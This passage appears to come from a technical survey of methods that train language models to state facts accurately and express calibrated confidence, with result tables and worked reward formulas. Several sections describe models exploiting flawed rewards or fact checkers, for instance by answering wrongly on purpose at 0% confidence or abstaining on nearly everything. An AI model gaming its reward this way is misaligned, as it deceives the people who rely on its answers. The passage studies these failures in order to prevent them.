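Both models became more precise. Llama made more true claims and slightly more false ones, while Phi-3 made fewer of both, and most of the claims it dropped were false. Neither could have learned new facts, because the training used only the model's own answers, so Llama must have become better at stating facts it had already stored. Chen and colleagues think Phi-3's answers became shorter because its claims recurred less often, so a long answer usually lowered its score.

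Shortness alone doesn't explain Phi-3's gain. Training it to prefer the shortest answer instead cut its biographies to about 11 claims but left precision near 43%. The models also did about two points better on average than versions trained with FactAlign, a method that does check claims against Wikipedia. This is encouraging because the biographies were a different task from the training questions.

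In a second round of training, Phi-3's average consistency score rose from 1.3 to 2.3, but its precision on biographies fell from 51.8% to 48.2%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. A developer who used consistency as the only measure of accuracy would have mistaken the second round for an improvement.

### Correcting preferences for the wrong answer

The methods above mostly build new preference pairs. F-DPO, which Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, propose, repairs existing ones. GPT-4o mini labels each answer h = 0 if it is factual and h = 1 if it contains a hallucination. If the preferred answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, the two swap places. The loss then becomes

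loss = −ln σ( β × (m − λ × Δh) )

Here m is the logarithm of the factor by which training has raised the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one, as in ordinary DPO, and Δh is the rejected answer's label minus the preferred answer's. After any swap, Δh is 1 if only the preferred answer is factual and 0 if the labels match. When Δh is 0, the loss is the same as in ordinary DPO. The researchers set λ to 100.

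In the Forth Bridge example, the labeler preferred a well-written paragraph giving the date as 1889 over the bare answer "1890". Ordinary DPO would make the paragraph more likely. F-DPO computes Δh = 0 − 1 = −1 and swaps the preferred and rejected answers, which changes Δh to 1. At the start of training m is 0, so with β = 0.1 the loss is −ln σ(−10), or about 10, compared with 0.69 for ordinary DPO on the corrected pair.

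The initial push toward "1890" is only twice as strong as in ordinary DPO, but it lasts far longer. When m reaches 20, the push in ordinary DPO has dropped to 12% of its maximum, while in F-DPO it is still at full strength. The F-DPO loss doesn't fall to 0.69 until m reaches 100, a shift in the odds by a factor of about 10⁴³. Training stops long before then, but such a high target does nothing to preserve the model's uncertainty about the answer, and Chaduvula and colleagues report no calibration results.

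They trained seven instruction-tuned models on 45,000 pairs, many containing errors that a language model had inserted into correct answers. GPT-4o mini scored the models' answers from 0 to 10, and scores below 5 counted as hallucinations. The table gives hallucination rates on held-out prompts from the same source and on AlpacaEval, a separate set of general instructions.

| Model | Held-out, before | Held-out, DPO | Held-out, F-DPO | AlpacaEval, before | AlpacaEval, F-DPO |
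|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% | 11.0% | 9.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% | 2.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% | 4.4% | 4.5% |

Ordinary DPO increased hallucinations in five of the seven models, which is further evidence that common preference data can reward falsehoods. F-DPO beat ordinary DPO in every model, though Gemma 2 2B still ended up worse than it started. Both parts of the method usually helped. For Qwen2 7B, the hallucination rate was 23.8% with ordinary DPO, 17.6% with swapping alone, 15.0% with the λ term alone, and 8.2% with both.

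Most of the gain disappeared on AlpacaEval, where the models had few hallucinations to remove. Qwen3 8B, which improved most on the held-out prompts, got slightly worse there and a little less helpful. But on TruthfulQA, F-DPO raised Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy at picking the one true answer from 50.0% to 58.5%, while ordinary DPO lowered it to 47.2%. Because TruthfulQA has its own answer key, this result is the best evidence that F-DPO does more than raise its judge's scores, but it covers only one of the seven models.

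*TUR-DPO* (Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues, 2026) modifies DPO by giving less weight to pairs for which an automatic analysis of the answers' reasoning is unstable, and by adding a term for how coherent each answer's claims are. On open questions, the score rose from 41.8 under ordinary DPO to 45.1 when a language model graded the answers, but only from 45.0 to 45.7 when people graded them.

### Making "I don't know" better than a wrong answer

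DPO variants like these teach a model to prefer true claims, but most of their training pairs don't include abstention as an option. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead discourages guessing by scoring wrong answers below abstentions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 1. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

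If a group contains one right answer, two wrong ones and one abstention, the average reward is −0.25. The abstention is above average, so it becomes more likely, although the right answer gains more. If the group instead has two right answers, one wrong one and one abstention, the average is 0.25 and the abstention becomes less likely. Abstaining therefore becomes more likely whenever the model's attempts are wrong more often than right. This is the same 50% threshold as a one-point penalty sets in the scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose. For comparison, the TruthRL experiments also include a two-way reward, which gives 1 for right answers and −1 for everything else, including abstentions.

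Wei and colleagues trained on questions from CRAG, a set of factual questions that comes with web pages, and tested on CRAG and three other question sets. Here are Llama 3.1 8B's averages over all four:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| **From memory** | | | |
| Before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Two-way reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
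| **With retrieved documents** | | | |
| Before training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Two-way reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Rewarding only accuracy gave the most correct answers and eliminated abstention, as in the last stage of Tülu 3's training. It also made disagreement among sampled answers less useful for catching errors. Before accuracy-only training, majority voting over more samples steadily reduced errors on CRAG, but afterward it helped much less.

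When the model answered from memory, TruthRL converted most of its wrong answers into abstentions and lost few right ones. Of the answers it still gave, 60% were right, up from 38%. The model had become much better at telling which questions it could answer, but it had not learned more facts. With documents, it also answered more questions correctly, so it must have learned to use the documents better. But for Qwen2.5 7B, the share of right answers fell from 38.6% to 37.6% with documents and from 22.7% to 18.6% without.

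TruthRL also cut the wrong answers of a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, from 28.6% to 21.0%, while its right answers stayed at about 51%. GPT-5 gave more wrong answers than the trained Llama model (28.3%) but also more right ones (65.1%), so it would still score higher if each right answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost one.

The effects of the abstention training carried over to new subjects. After training only on CRAG, Llama 3.1 8B gave fewer wrong answers on GSM8K's mathematics problems (12.7%, down from 16.3%) and slightly more right ones. An alternative called R-Tuning uses SFT to teach "I don't know" on questions that the model never got right in 256 attempts. Trained this way, the same model did not learn when to use the phrase and abstained on 91% of the mathematics problems.

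DPO with similar information did much worse than TruthRL. Wei and colleagues paired wrong answers with right ones, or with "I don't know" if the model had never found the right answer. When the model was given documents, one round of DPO left 51.1% of answers wrong. Three more rounds, each with fresh pairs, cut this to 31.7%, but a fourth raised it to 42.8%. Truthful preferences are evidently not enough if the pairs stay fixed while the model changes.

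Developers can also adjust the reward for abstaining to choose between caution and coverage. On CRAG with documents, raising the reward from 0 to 0.5 cut wrong answers from 19.4% to 15.8%, but it also cut right answers from 56.6% to 50.5%.

### Dependence on automatic fact checkers

Except for the methods based on self-agreement, all of this training relies on software to decide what is true, so a model can improve its score by exploiting the checker's mistakes. Lin and colleagues used a checker as a reward, but when it and people ranked answers by number of errors, the rank correlation was only 0.34, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. They tried to improve the checker by skipping sentences that made no factual claim, but the filter also skipped some that did, including a statement that the Commodore 64 computer "was succeeded by the Commodore 128", and precision on biographies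 fell by two points as a result. FActScore, which measured the final results, compares claims only with Wikipedia, so it can mark a true claim as false because Wikipedia doesn't mention it.

In the TruthRL experiments, training failed when a simple matching rule replaced the language model that marked answers. The model being trained learned to abstain on nearly every question and got almost none right, presumably because the rule rejected correct answers that were worded differently from the answer key, so answering was rarely rewarded. The working version used Llama 3.3 70B to compare answers with the key, and the improvement held when two other models did the final marking. Having a key makes marking much easier, because the marker only has to compare two answers rather than check the fact itself.

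Most of F-DPO's prompts have no answer key, and GPT-4o mini both labeled the training data and scored the results. Its scores correlated well with human ratings on a sample (0.8), but Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that the judge and the trained model could share blind spots. The scores also reflected more than accuracy. For example, a refusal to explain how to break an agency's encryption got 9 out of 10 for factuality, while an answer that went along with the request got 1.

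A bigger concern is that F-DPO's instructions for labeling the training data could discourage models from admitting doubt. They required GPT-4o mini to class an answer as hallucinated if it was vague, incomplete or impossible to verify. GPT-4o mini could therefore give that label to an honest "I'm not sure, but probably 1890", and F-DPO would then train the model to prefer a plain "1890".

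## Training experiments aimed at numerical confidence

A model can become more accurate while its confidence figures stay as misleading as before. Some researchers correct those figures by adjusting the model's probabilities after training. Others train the model with a loss or reward that depends on how well its confidence matches its accuracy.

### Temperature scaling and its limits

Temperature scaling is the standard correction for a finished model. It divides the model's score z for each possible answer by the same number, τ, before the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

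probability of answer i = exp(zᵢ/τ) / (sum of exp(zⱼ/τ) over all answers j)

Developers pick the temperature τ that works best on questions with known answers. A τ above 1 lowers the model's confidence. Changing τ doesn't affect how the model ranks the answers, so accuracy stays the same.

A single temperature can't correct calibration errors that differ between subjects. Suppose a model answers two-option questions with 95% confidence, and is right 80% of the time in history and 95% of the time in arithmetic. A temperature of about 2.1 lowers its confidence to 80%, which matches its accuracy in history but makes it 15 points underconfident in arithmetic.

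Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, measured this problem in four models that had gone through RLHF or DPO. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions after fitting the temperature either on similar questions or on Alpaca, the set of general instructions. They also tested their own method, CALM, which they trained on Alpaca:

| Model | ECE, no correction | ECE, temperature from similar questions | ECE, temperature from Alpaca | ECE, CALM | Accuracy before → after CALM |
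|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 | 0.105 | 66.8% → 64.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 | 0.038 | 44.7% → 45.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 | 0.088 | 59.7% → 59.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 | 0.082 | 59.8% → 51.6% |

A temperature fitted on similar questions worked well for all four models, but one fitted on Alpaca left two of them worse than they were with no correction.

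CALM changes the model itself through bilevel optimization, in which one optimization is nested inside another. The inner one fine-tunes the model on known answers, with a separate temperature and offset for every token in the vocabulary. The outer one adjusts those temperatures and offsets to maximize the entropy of the model's predictions on held-out questions, which spreads its probability over more answers. Exact nested optimization would take far too much computation for a language model, so Jin and colleagues use an approximation.

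Entropy does not measure whether answers are right, so maximizing it lowers confidence in an underconfident model as readily as in an overconfident one. Jin and colleagues argue that most tuned models are overconfident, so their confidence should reach the right level as it falls, and the inner training should keep it from falling too far. For each method, they chose the settings with the lowest ECE among those that kept accuracy above 80% of its original level, which allowed Mistral's accuracy to drop by eight points.

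CALM is most useful when developers don't know what users will ask. When the training and test questions were of the same kind, temperature scaling had a lower ECE than CALM on all four models. CALM also helped a little on open questions. When trained on one trivia set and tested on another, it lowered average calibration error from 0.085 to 0.067, with confidence measured by how often sampled answers agreed in meaning.

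### When better calibration costs accuracy

Retraining a model to improve its calibration can also change its answers, so calibration and accuracy may conflict. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) try to identify when this happens. Their threshold is the highest accuracy a given kind of model can have with an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. Models below the threshold are in the "calibratable regime" and can reach zero ECE without losing accuracy, while models above it are in the "non-calibratable regime" and would have to lose some.

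The second half of this claim is true by definition, since the threshold is the highest accuracy compatible with zero ECE. The threshold describes what a particular kind of network can learn. It isn't a mathematical limit on calibration, because any model can reach zero ECE by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence every time. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to calculate the threshold.

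The framework led them to two training methods, which they applied after RLHF or DPO using 3,000 multiple-choice questions:

1. Calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT) trains the model to predict the correct answer letter. Its logarithmic loss is a proper scoring rule, so it rewards accurate probabilities for the letters.
2. The regularized version (RCFT) also trains the model to predict the text of each question, which raises accuracy much further. To limit the resulting overconfidence, it groups questions by the model's confidence, measures accuracy in each group, and penalizes the model for the gap between the two.

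On new questions from the same sets, the results were:

| Model | ECE before | ECE, CFT | ECE, RCFT | Accuracy before | Accuracy, CFT | Accuracy, RCFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.195 | 0.024 | 0.090 | 62.3% | 64.1% | 83.4% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.038 | 0.047 | 43.4% | 44.8% | 60.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.054 | 0.099 | 62.1% | 66.1% | 85.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.065 | 0.098 | 63.3% | 65.1% | 83.0% |

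CFT improved both calibration and accuracy in all four models, which Xiao and colleagues take as evidence that preference-tuned models usually start in the calibratable regime. RCFT's large accuracy gains didn't carry over to a separate set of science questions, where it was about as accurate as CFT. On those questions, CFT still reduced ECE from between 0.09 and 0.13 to between 0.02 and 0.07. RCFT's penalty has to be combined with its accuracy term, because training on the penalty alone produced nearly perfect ECE but 25% accuracy, the level of random guessing.

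A later test casts doubt on how reliable CFT is. Jin and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Xiao's, reran CFT on the same four models and got an ECE of about 0.24 for each. Accuracy rose by 5 to 12 points, compared with 1 to 4 in the original run. The theory suggests that the second run may have trained the models past the point where calibration was best. If so, CFT works only when training stops at a carefully chosen point.

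### Rewarding accuracy and calibration together

These methods mostly correct the probabilities of answer letters, which users rarely see. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead train the confidence that a model states after reasoning about an open question. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

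reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first term is the ordinary reward for correctness, and the second subtracts the answer's Brier score.

If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

Suppose a model answers that the Forth Bridge opened in 1890 and has a 60% chance of being right. Stating 100% confidence earns an average reward of 0.2, while stating 60% earns 0.36. The ordinary reward averages 0.6 in both cases, so it gives no incentive to state the accurate figure.

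Since the squared gap (q − p)² is never negative, an answer's expected reward is highest when the model states q = p, where it equals p². Because p² grows with p, the answer most likely to be correct has the highest achievable expected reward. If 1889 has a 25% chance of being right, the expected reward for giving that year is at most about 0.06, compared with 0.36 for 1890. A deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence earns nothing. The calibration term therefore does not reduce accuracy at the optimum.

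The reward needs a correctness term because the Brier penalty alone can favor a wrong answer over one that is probably right. Under that penalty, an answer with a 60% chance of being right scores at best −0.24 on average, while an answer certain to be wrong scores 0 if the model states 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the penalty alone, its accuracy fell to zero and its calibration became perfect.

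Swapping the Brier score for another proper scoring rule can bring the same problem back. The logarithmic score adds ln q to the reward for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. At p = 0.3, accurate confidence then earns

0.3 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.7 × ln 0.7 = −0.31

while a surely wrong answer at 0% again earns 0. The model does better by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%.

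Damani and colleagues prove a general condition for avoiding this. Let λ be the bonus for a right answer, and S(p, 1) and S(p, 0) the penalties for stating confidence p when the answer is right and wrong. If the model always states accurate confidence, a small increase in p changes its expected reward at the rate

λ − S(p, 1) + S(p, 0)

The bonus for a correct answer must be at least as large as the penalty for stating confidence p when the answer is right minus the penalty when it is wrong. Otherwise, a less likely answer could earn more. With the Brier score, this difference is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which is at most 1, so a bonus of 1 is enough. With the logarithmic score, it is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no finite bonus is enough for every p.

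### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. They trained other copies on 15,000 mathematics problems. For comparison, they used ordinary correct-or-incorrect rewards, with and without a second 7-billion-parameter model that learned to predict whether the first model's answers were right. Out-of-domain results are averages over five or six other question sets.

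| Training | Accuracy, in domain | ECE, in domain | AUROC, in domain | Accuracy, out of domain | ECE, out of domain | AUROC, out of domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HotpotQA** | | | | | | |
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary reward, separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
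| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| **Mathematics** | | | | | | |
| Base model | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 | 47.8% | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Ordinary reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Ordinary reward, separate confidence model | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 | 52.5% | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

RLCR came within a percentage point of the ordinary reward's accuracy on questions like those in its training, and was far better calibrated. Unlike the corrected reward models of Leng and colleagues, it also improved AUROC considerably, so its confidence figures help users identify wrong answers.

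Damani and colleagues say that ordinary reinforcement learning harms calibration, but in their experiments it did so only out of domain. In domain, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.53 to 0.37 on HotpotQA and from 0.39 to 0.26 on mathematics, because the models became more accurate while remaining very confident. After this training, however, stated confidence was useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC near 0.5, which is chance level.

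RLCR's benefit came mostly from the reward and less from the written analysis of doubt. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding the analysis to the model trained with the ordinary reward lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Skipping the analysis also cut response length by more than half, which is useful where speed matters.

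They also tested a reward for abstention like the one in TruthRL, giving 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. The model trained with this reward had an ECE of 0.31 when it had to answer every question and state its confidence. The reward only teaches a model to judge whether its chance of being right is above 50%, so the model has no reason to distinguish 60% from 90%.

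RLCR makes confidence more consistent between runs. If a model gives the answer 1890 with 70% confidence in one session and 1889 with 60% in another, at least one figure is too high, since both years can't be right. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's average confidences in its different answers to a question usually added up to about 100%. On unfamiliar question sets they exceeded 100%, though by less than the ordinary model's did. Weighting each answer by its stated confidence also made majority voting more accurate.

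### Rewards that encourage wrong answers

Whether a flawed reward does damage depends on the model and the data. Damani and colleagues first tried the logarithmic reward on a toy task in which a model sees up to five random draws and predicts the next. The model soon gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence almost every time, and its accuracy fell to zero. The same reward caused no such collapse on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for RLCR.

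Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, found the failure on real questions. They trained Qwen2.5 3B on a similar version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, and measured accuracy by difficulty:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier score (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
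| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness plus 0.19 × logarithmic score | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |

Doubling the Brier penalty changes the best expected reward from p² to 2p² − p, which is negative when p is below 50%. The model should therefore give up on its harder questions first, and the table fits this. With the flawed rewards, it sometimes replied "Unknown" at 0% confidence. Reducing the logarithmic score's weight to 0.19 prevented this, because the correctness bonus then outweighs the score's incentive to answer wrongly at every confidence above about 0.5%.

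The loss of accuracy varied widely between datasets. Doubling the Brier penalty hardly reduced accuracy on one set of mathematics problems, but on a harder set it reduced accuracy to almost zero, as did the full logarithmic score. A developer who tested such a reward on only one dataset could easily miss the flaw.

Tan and colleagues also connect RLCR with the scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose, in which a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points when the question states a confidence threshold t. Behaviorally calibrated reinforcement learning, which Wu and colleagues developed from this idea in 2026, turns a stated confidence into a decision at every threshold. A model that states 60% counts as answering at all thresholds below 60% and abstaining at those above. Its reward is a weighted sum of the resulting scores, with w(t) as the weight given to threshold t:

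- for a right answer at confidence q, the integral of w(t) from 0 to q
- for a wrong answer, minus the integral of w(t) × t/(1 − t) from 0 to q

If w(t) = 2(1 − t), these come to 1 − (1 − q)² and −q², which are RLCR's rewards. RLCR is thus equivalent to averaging Kalai and colleagues' score over all thresholds, with more weight on the low ones. A developer who cares most about avoiding serious errors can put more weight on high thresholds.

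With equal weights, the reward is q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, which punishes overconfidence more than underconfidence. Accurate confidence is still the best policy in theory under either weighting, but training never reaches the optimum in practice, and the weights affect whether the model errs towards overconfidence or underconfidence. Tan and colleagues found that rewards that were harsher on overconfidence generally produced less confident models. Harsher rewards can also lower accuracy. On the harder mathematics set, Qwen2.5 3B solved 33% of the easiest problems when trained with the equal-weight reward and 53% when rewarded for correctness only, even though the equal-weight reward satisfies the conditions that should prevent deliberate errors.

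### Two other ways to train stated confidence

Reinforcement learning isn't necessary if the aim is only to correct the confidence figure. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, let a model answer a question, then read the probability it gives to each of the 101 confidence tokens from 0 to 100. Their loss is the average Brier score over those probabilities:

loss = sum over i of (probability of token i) × (c − i/100)²

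If an answer is wrong and the model is equally likely to write 20 or 90 as its confidence, the loss is 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.425. The expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the figure closest to its true chance of being right, so a fully trained model would state that figure every time. The loss applies only to the confidence, so training doesn't reward the model for choosing a wrong answer that is easier to judge.

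Li and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA and tested them there and on four other question sets:

| Model | ECE on HotpotQA, before → after | Average ECE on four other sets, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.23 → 0.13 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.68 → 0.10 | 0.38 → 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.31 → 0.25 |

ConfTuner lowered expected calibration error (ECE) in every combination of model and question set, and on average it beat two earlier training methods. But Qwen2.5 remained very overconfident, even on new questions from HotpotQA, the set it had trained on, so the theoretical guarantee is little help in predicting how well calibrated a given model will become.

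*RL-ARC* adds a second confidence figure to RLCR. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, ask the model how sure it is of its reasoning as well as its answer. When the answer is right, they subtract a penalty proportional to the squared gap between the two figures. When it is wrong, they subtract a penalty proportional to the square of its confidence in the reasoning. After training on mathematics, the results on six sets of other questions were:

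| Training | Qwen2.5 7B accuracy | Qwen2.5 7B ECE | Qwen2.5 7B AUROC | Qwen3 8B accuracy | Qwen3 8B ECE | Qwen3 8B AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 47.6% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 47.2% | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Behavioral calibration | 47.0% | 0.22 | 0.51 | 51.4% | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| RLCR | 46.0% | 0.20 | 0.54 | 51.0% | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| RL-ARC | 47.3% | 0.16 | 0.54 | 51.6% | 0.17 | 0.69 |

The version of behavioral calibration in this table combines confidence figures from throughout the model's reasoning. All three calibration methods greatly reduced ECE without much effect on accuracy, and RL-ARC did best.

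Some of RL-ARC's advantage may come from lowering confidence in general. Because of its extra penalties, the reward is no longer a proper scoring rule. If both penalties have a weight of 1, a model whose answer is 60% likely to be right gets the highest expected reward by stating about 48%. This bias helps on unfamiliar questions, where these models are usually overconfident, but it would hurt an already well-calibrated model. Consistent with a general drop in confidence, RL-ARC was no better than RLCR at separating Qwen2.5's right answers from its wrong ones, although it was slightly better with Qwen3. Lee and Lee found that the penalty on wrong answers accounted for the reduction in ECE.

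### Confidence in each claim of a long answer

A single confidence score is of little use for a biography with thirty claims, some certain and some guessed. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, train a model to break its answer into separate claims and state a confidence for each. Software then checks the claims against evidence it finds on the web.

They first tried adding an RLCR-style Brier term for every claim to the reward for correct claims. This worked badly, and they blame GRPO, the training algorithm that TruthRL also uses, because it compares whole answers, which contain different claims. Suppose one answer makes ten claims, nine of them right, and states 90% confidence in each. Another makes ten claims, six of them right, and states 100% for the right ones and 0% for the wrong ones. The first gets 9 points for correctness and loses 0.9 in Brier penalties, so it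 scores 8.1. The second has no Brier penalty but scores only 6. Training therefore makes the first answer more likely, including its 90% confidence in every claim.

In the experiment, about 95% of the jointly trained model's confidence scores were above 0.9. Comparing more answers to each question helped only a little.

Liu and Wang's solution, CURE, trains confidence separately:

1. The model learns the required format by imitation, followed by reinforcement learning that rewards relevant and checkable claims.
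2. A larger model revises the confidence figures in its answers according to which claims passed the check. DPO then trains the model to prefer the revised version, which makes the same claims with different confidence.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards correct claims, while leaving out the tokens that express confidence, so that this stage doesn't directly train the model to sound surer.

DPO on ordinary preferences can harm calibration, but CURE's pairs keep the claims fixed and prefer the more accurate confidence.

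On FactBench, a set of questions that call for long factual answers, the results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Training after the format stage | Correct claims | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 0.157 | 0.200 | 0.605 |
| Joint reward, best version | 83.9% | 0.143 | 0.188 | 0.621 |
| DPO on confidence | 82.5% | 0.159 | 0.214 | 0.648 |
| DPO on confidence, then reward for correct claims (CURE) | 84.4% | 0.136 | 0.195 | 0.667 |

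CURE ranked claims better than joint training did, but its ECE was only slightly lower and its Brier score was worse. When 84.4% of claims are right, reporting 84.4% for every claim would give a Brier score of 0.13, so CURE's confidence figures are still poor as probabilities. Liu and Wang put more weight on AUROC because a model can do well on ECE and the Brier score by reporting its average accuracy for every claim, but a user who reads "70%" next to a claim also needs that figure to be calibrated.

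On biographies, CURE raised the share of correct claims from 45.7% to 65.9%, but ECE rose from 0.124 to 0.189 and AUROC fell slightly, from 0.691 to 0.676. The original model's confidence came from its token probabilities, while the CURE model stated a confidence for each claim, so the two were measured differently. Still, these results give no sign that training a model to state its confidence works better on this task than using its token probabilities.

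### New subjects, larger models and answers nobody can check

Confidence training transfers to new subjects, but with much less benefit. RLCR's ECE was 0.03 on HotpotQA and 0.21 on other question sets, where its confidence was therefore off by about 21 percentage points on average. The ordinary reward did far worse on those sets, with an ECE of 0.46, but RLCR's error is still too large for a user to take a figure like 80% literally. The second model, which was trained to predict errors, did about as well as RLCR on familiar questions and worse on new ones, which suggests that what it learned was partly specific to one subject.

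Averages across subjects also hide cases where a model looks well calibrated by coincidence. The ordinary model looked well calibrated on a set of common-sense questions because it states between 85% and 100% confidence on almost everything, and every method answered about 90% of those questions correctly. Developers who test transfer need question sets that range from easy to very hard, or they will sometimes mistake constant high confidence for good calibration.

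Training on a narrow subject can make a model's answers less accurate on other subjects. Damani and colleagues gave one model a short round of supervised fine-tuning before RLCR on mathematics. Its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, seven points lower than with RLCR alone. The model often worked out the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding an instruction to the prompt not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

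The models in these studies had roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading assistants. The gains from RLCR varied by model. On HotpotQA, it reduced ECE from 0.38 under the ordinary reward to 0.09 in OLMo 2 7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 in Qwen3 8B. Larger models may have better information about their own uncertainty, which training could use. But Damani and colleagues warn that larger models may also be more likely to exploit a reward for calibration alone by giving deliberately wrong answers. In theory, RLCR removes that incentive as long as the program that marks the answers is reliable.

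All these training methods require labels for which answers or claims are right, whether from an answer key or from evidence on the web. Such labels are hard to get for much of what people ask, and none exist for legal advice on an unsettled point or a summary that is accurate but misleading. Developers could use human preferences instead, as Leng and colleagues did with their corrected reward models, but the model's confidence would then reflect what raters like. Presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking for confidence requires no labels, though it mostly lowers confidence for right and wrong answers alike.

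Even some factual questions don't fit a reward that counts each answer as wholly right or wholly wrong. For example, an answer that gives the right year for the wrong bridge is partly right. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model should respond to a question that lacks essential information by saying "not enough information" at 100% confidence or by guessing at close to 0%.

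## Experiments on doubt expressed in words, and how readers take it

Few people who use an assistant see a confidence figure, so they have to rely on its wording, such as "The Forth Bridge opened in 1890" or "I think it was 1890, but I'm not sure". Training might teach a model to choose well between such wordings, but someone first has to decide what a hedge should match.

### Matching the facts or matching the model

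A hedge can match how often the model is right. If readers take "probably" to mean about 70%, about 70% of the claims the model introduces with "probably" should be true. Researchers call a hedge faithful if it instead matches the model's internal confidence, which they usually estimate by asking the same question many times and checking how often the answers agree.

Suppose a model has learned the wrong opening date for the Forth Bridge and answers 1889 in 20 sessions out of 20. The unhedged sentence "The Forth Bridge opened in 1889" is faithful, because the model's answers show no doubt. But if only 60% of the answers it gives this consistently are right, stating them without a hedge overstates its accuracy.

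Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, argue that the doubt a model expresses should match its internal uncertainty. If the model in the example wrote "I think it was 1889, but I'm really not sure", it would misrepresent its own state. Matching doubt to factual accuracy also requires a model to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and a model that can't do this would have to hedge every answer equally, but its internal uncertainty is always available in principle.

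Readers, however, mostly want to know whether the answer is true, and preference tuning can make a plain answer more faithful without making it more accurate. This happens if tuning raises agreement between sessions, say from 60% to 95%, without changing which answer is most common.

To measure faithfulness, Yona and colleagues compare two numbers for each claim:

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

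Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would assign to the claim from the wording alone, as estimated by a language model. Confidence is the share of 20 further answers that don't contradict the claim. Suppose a model writes "The bridge opened in 1890" and eight of the 20 further answers give another year. Decisiveness is then 1, and confidence and faithfulness are both 0.6. Answers that differ only in detail, such as "Queens, New York" and "New York City", count as agreeing.

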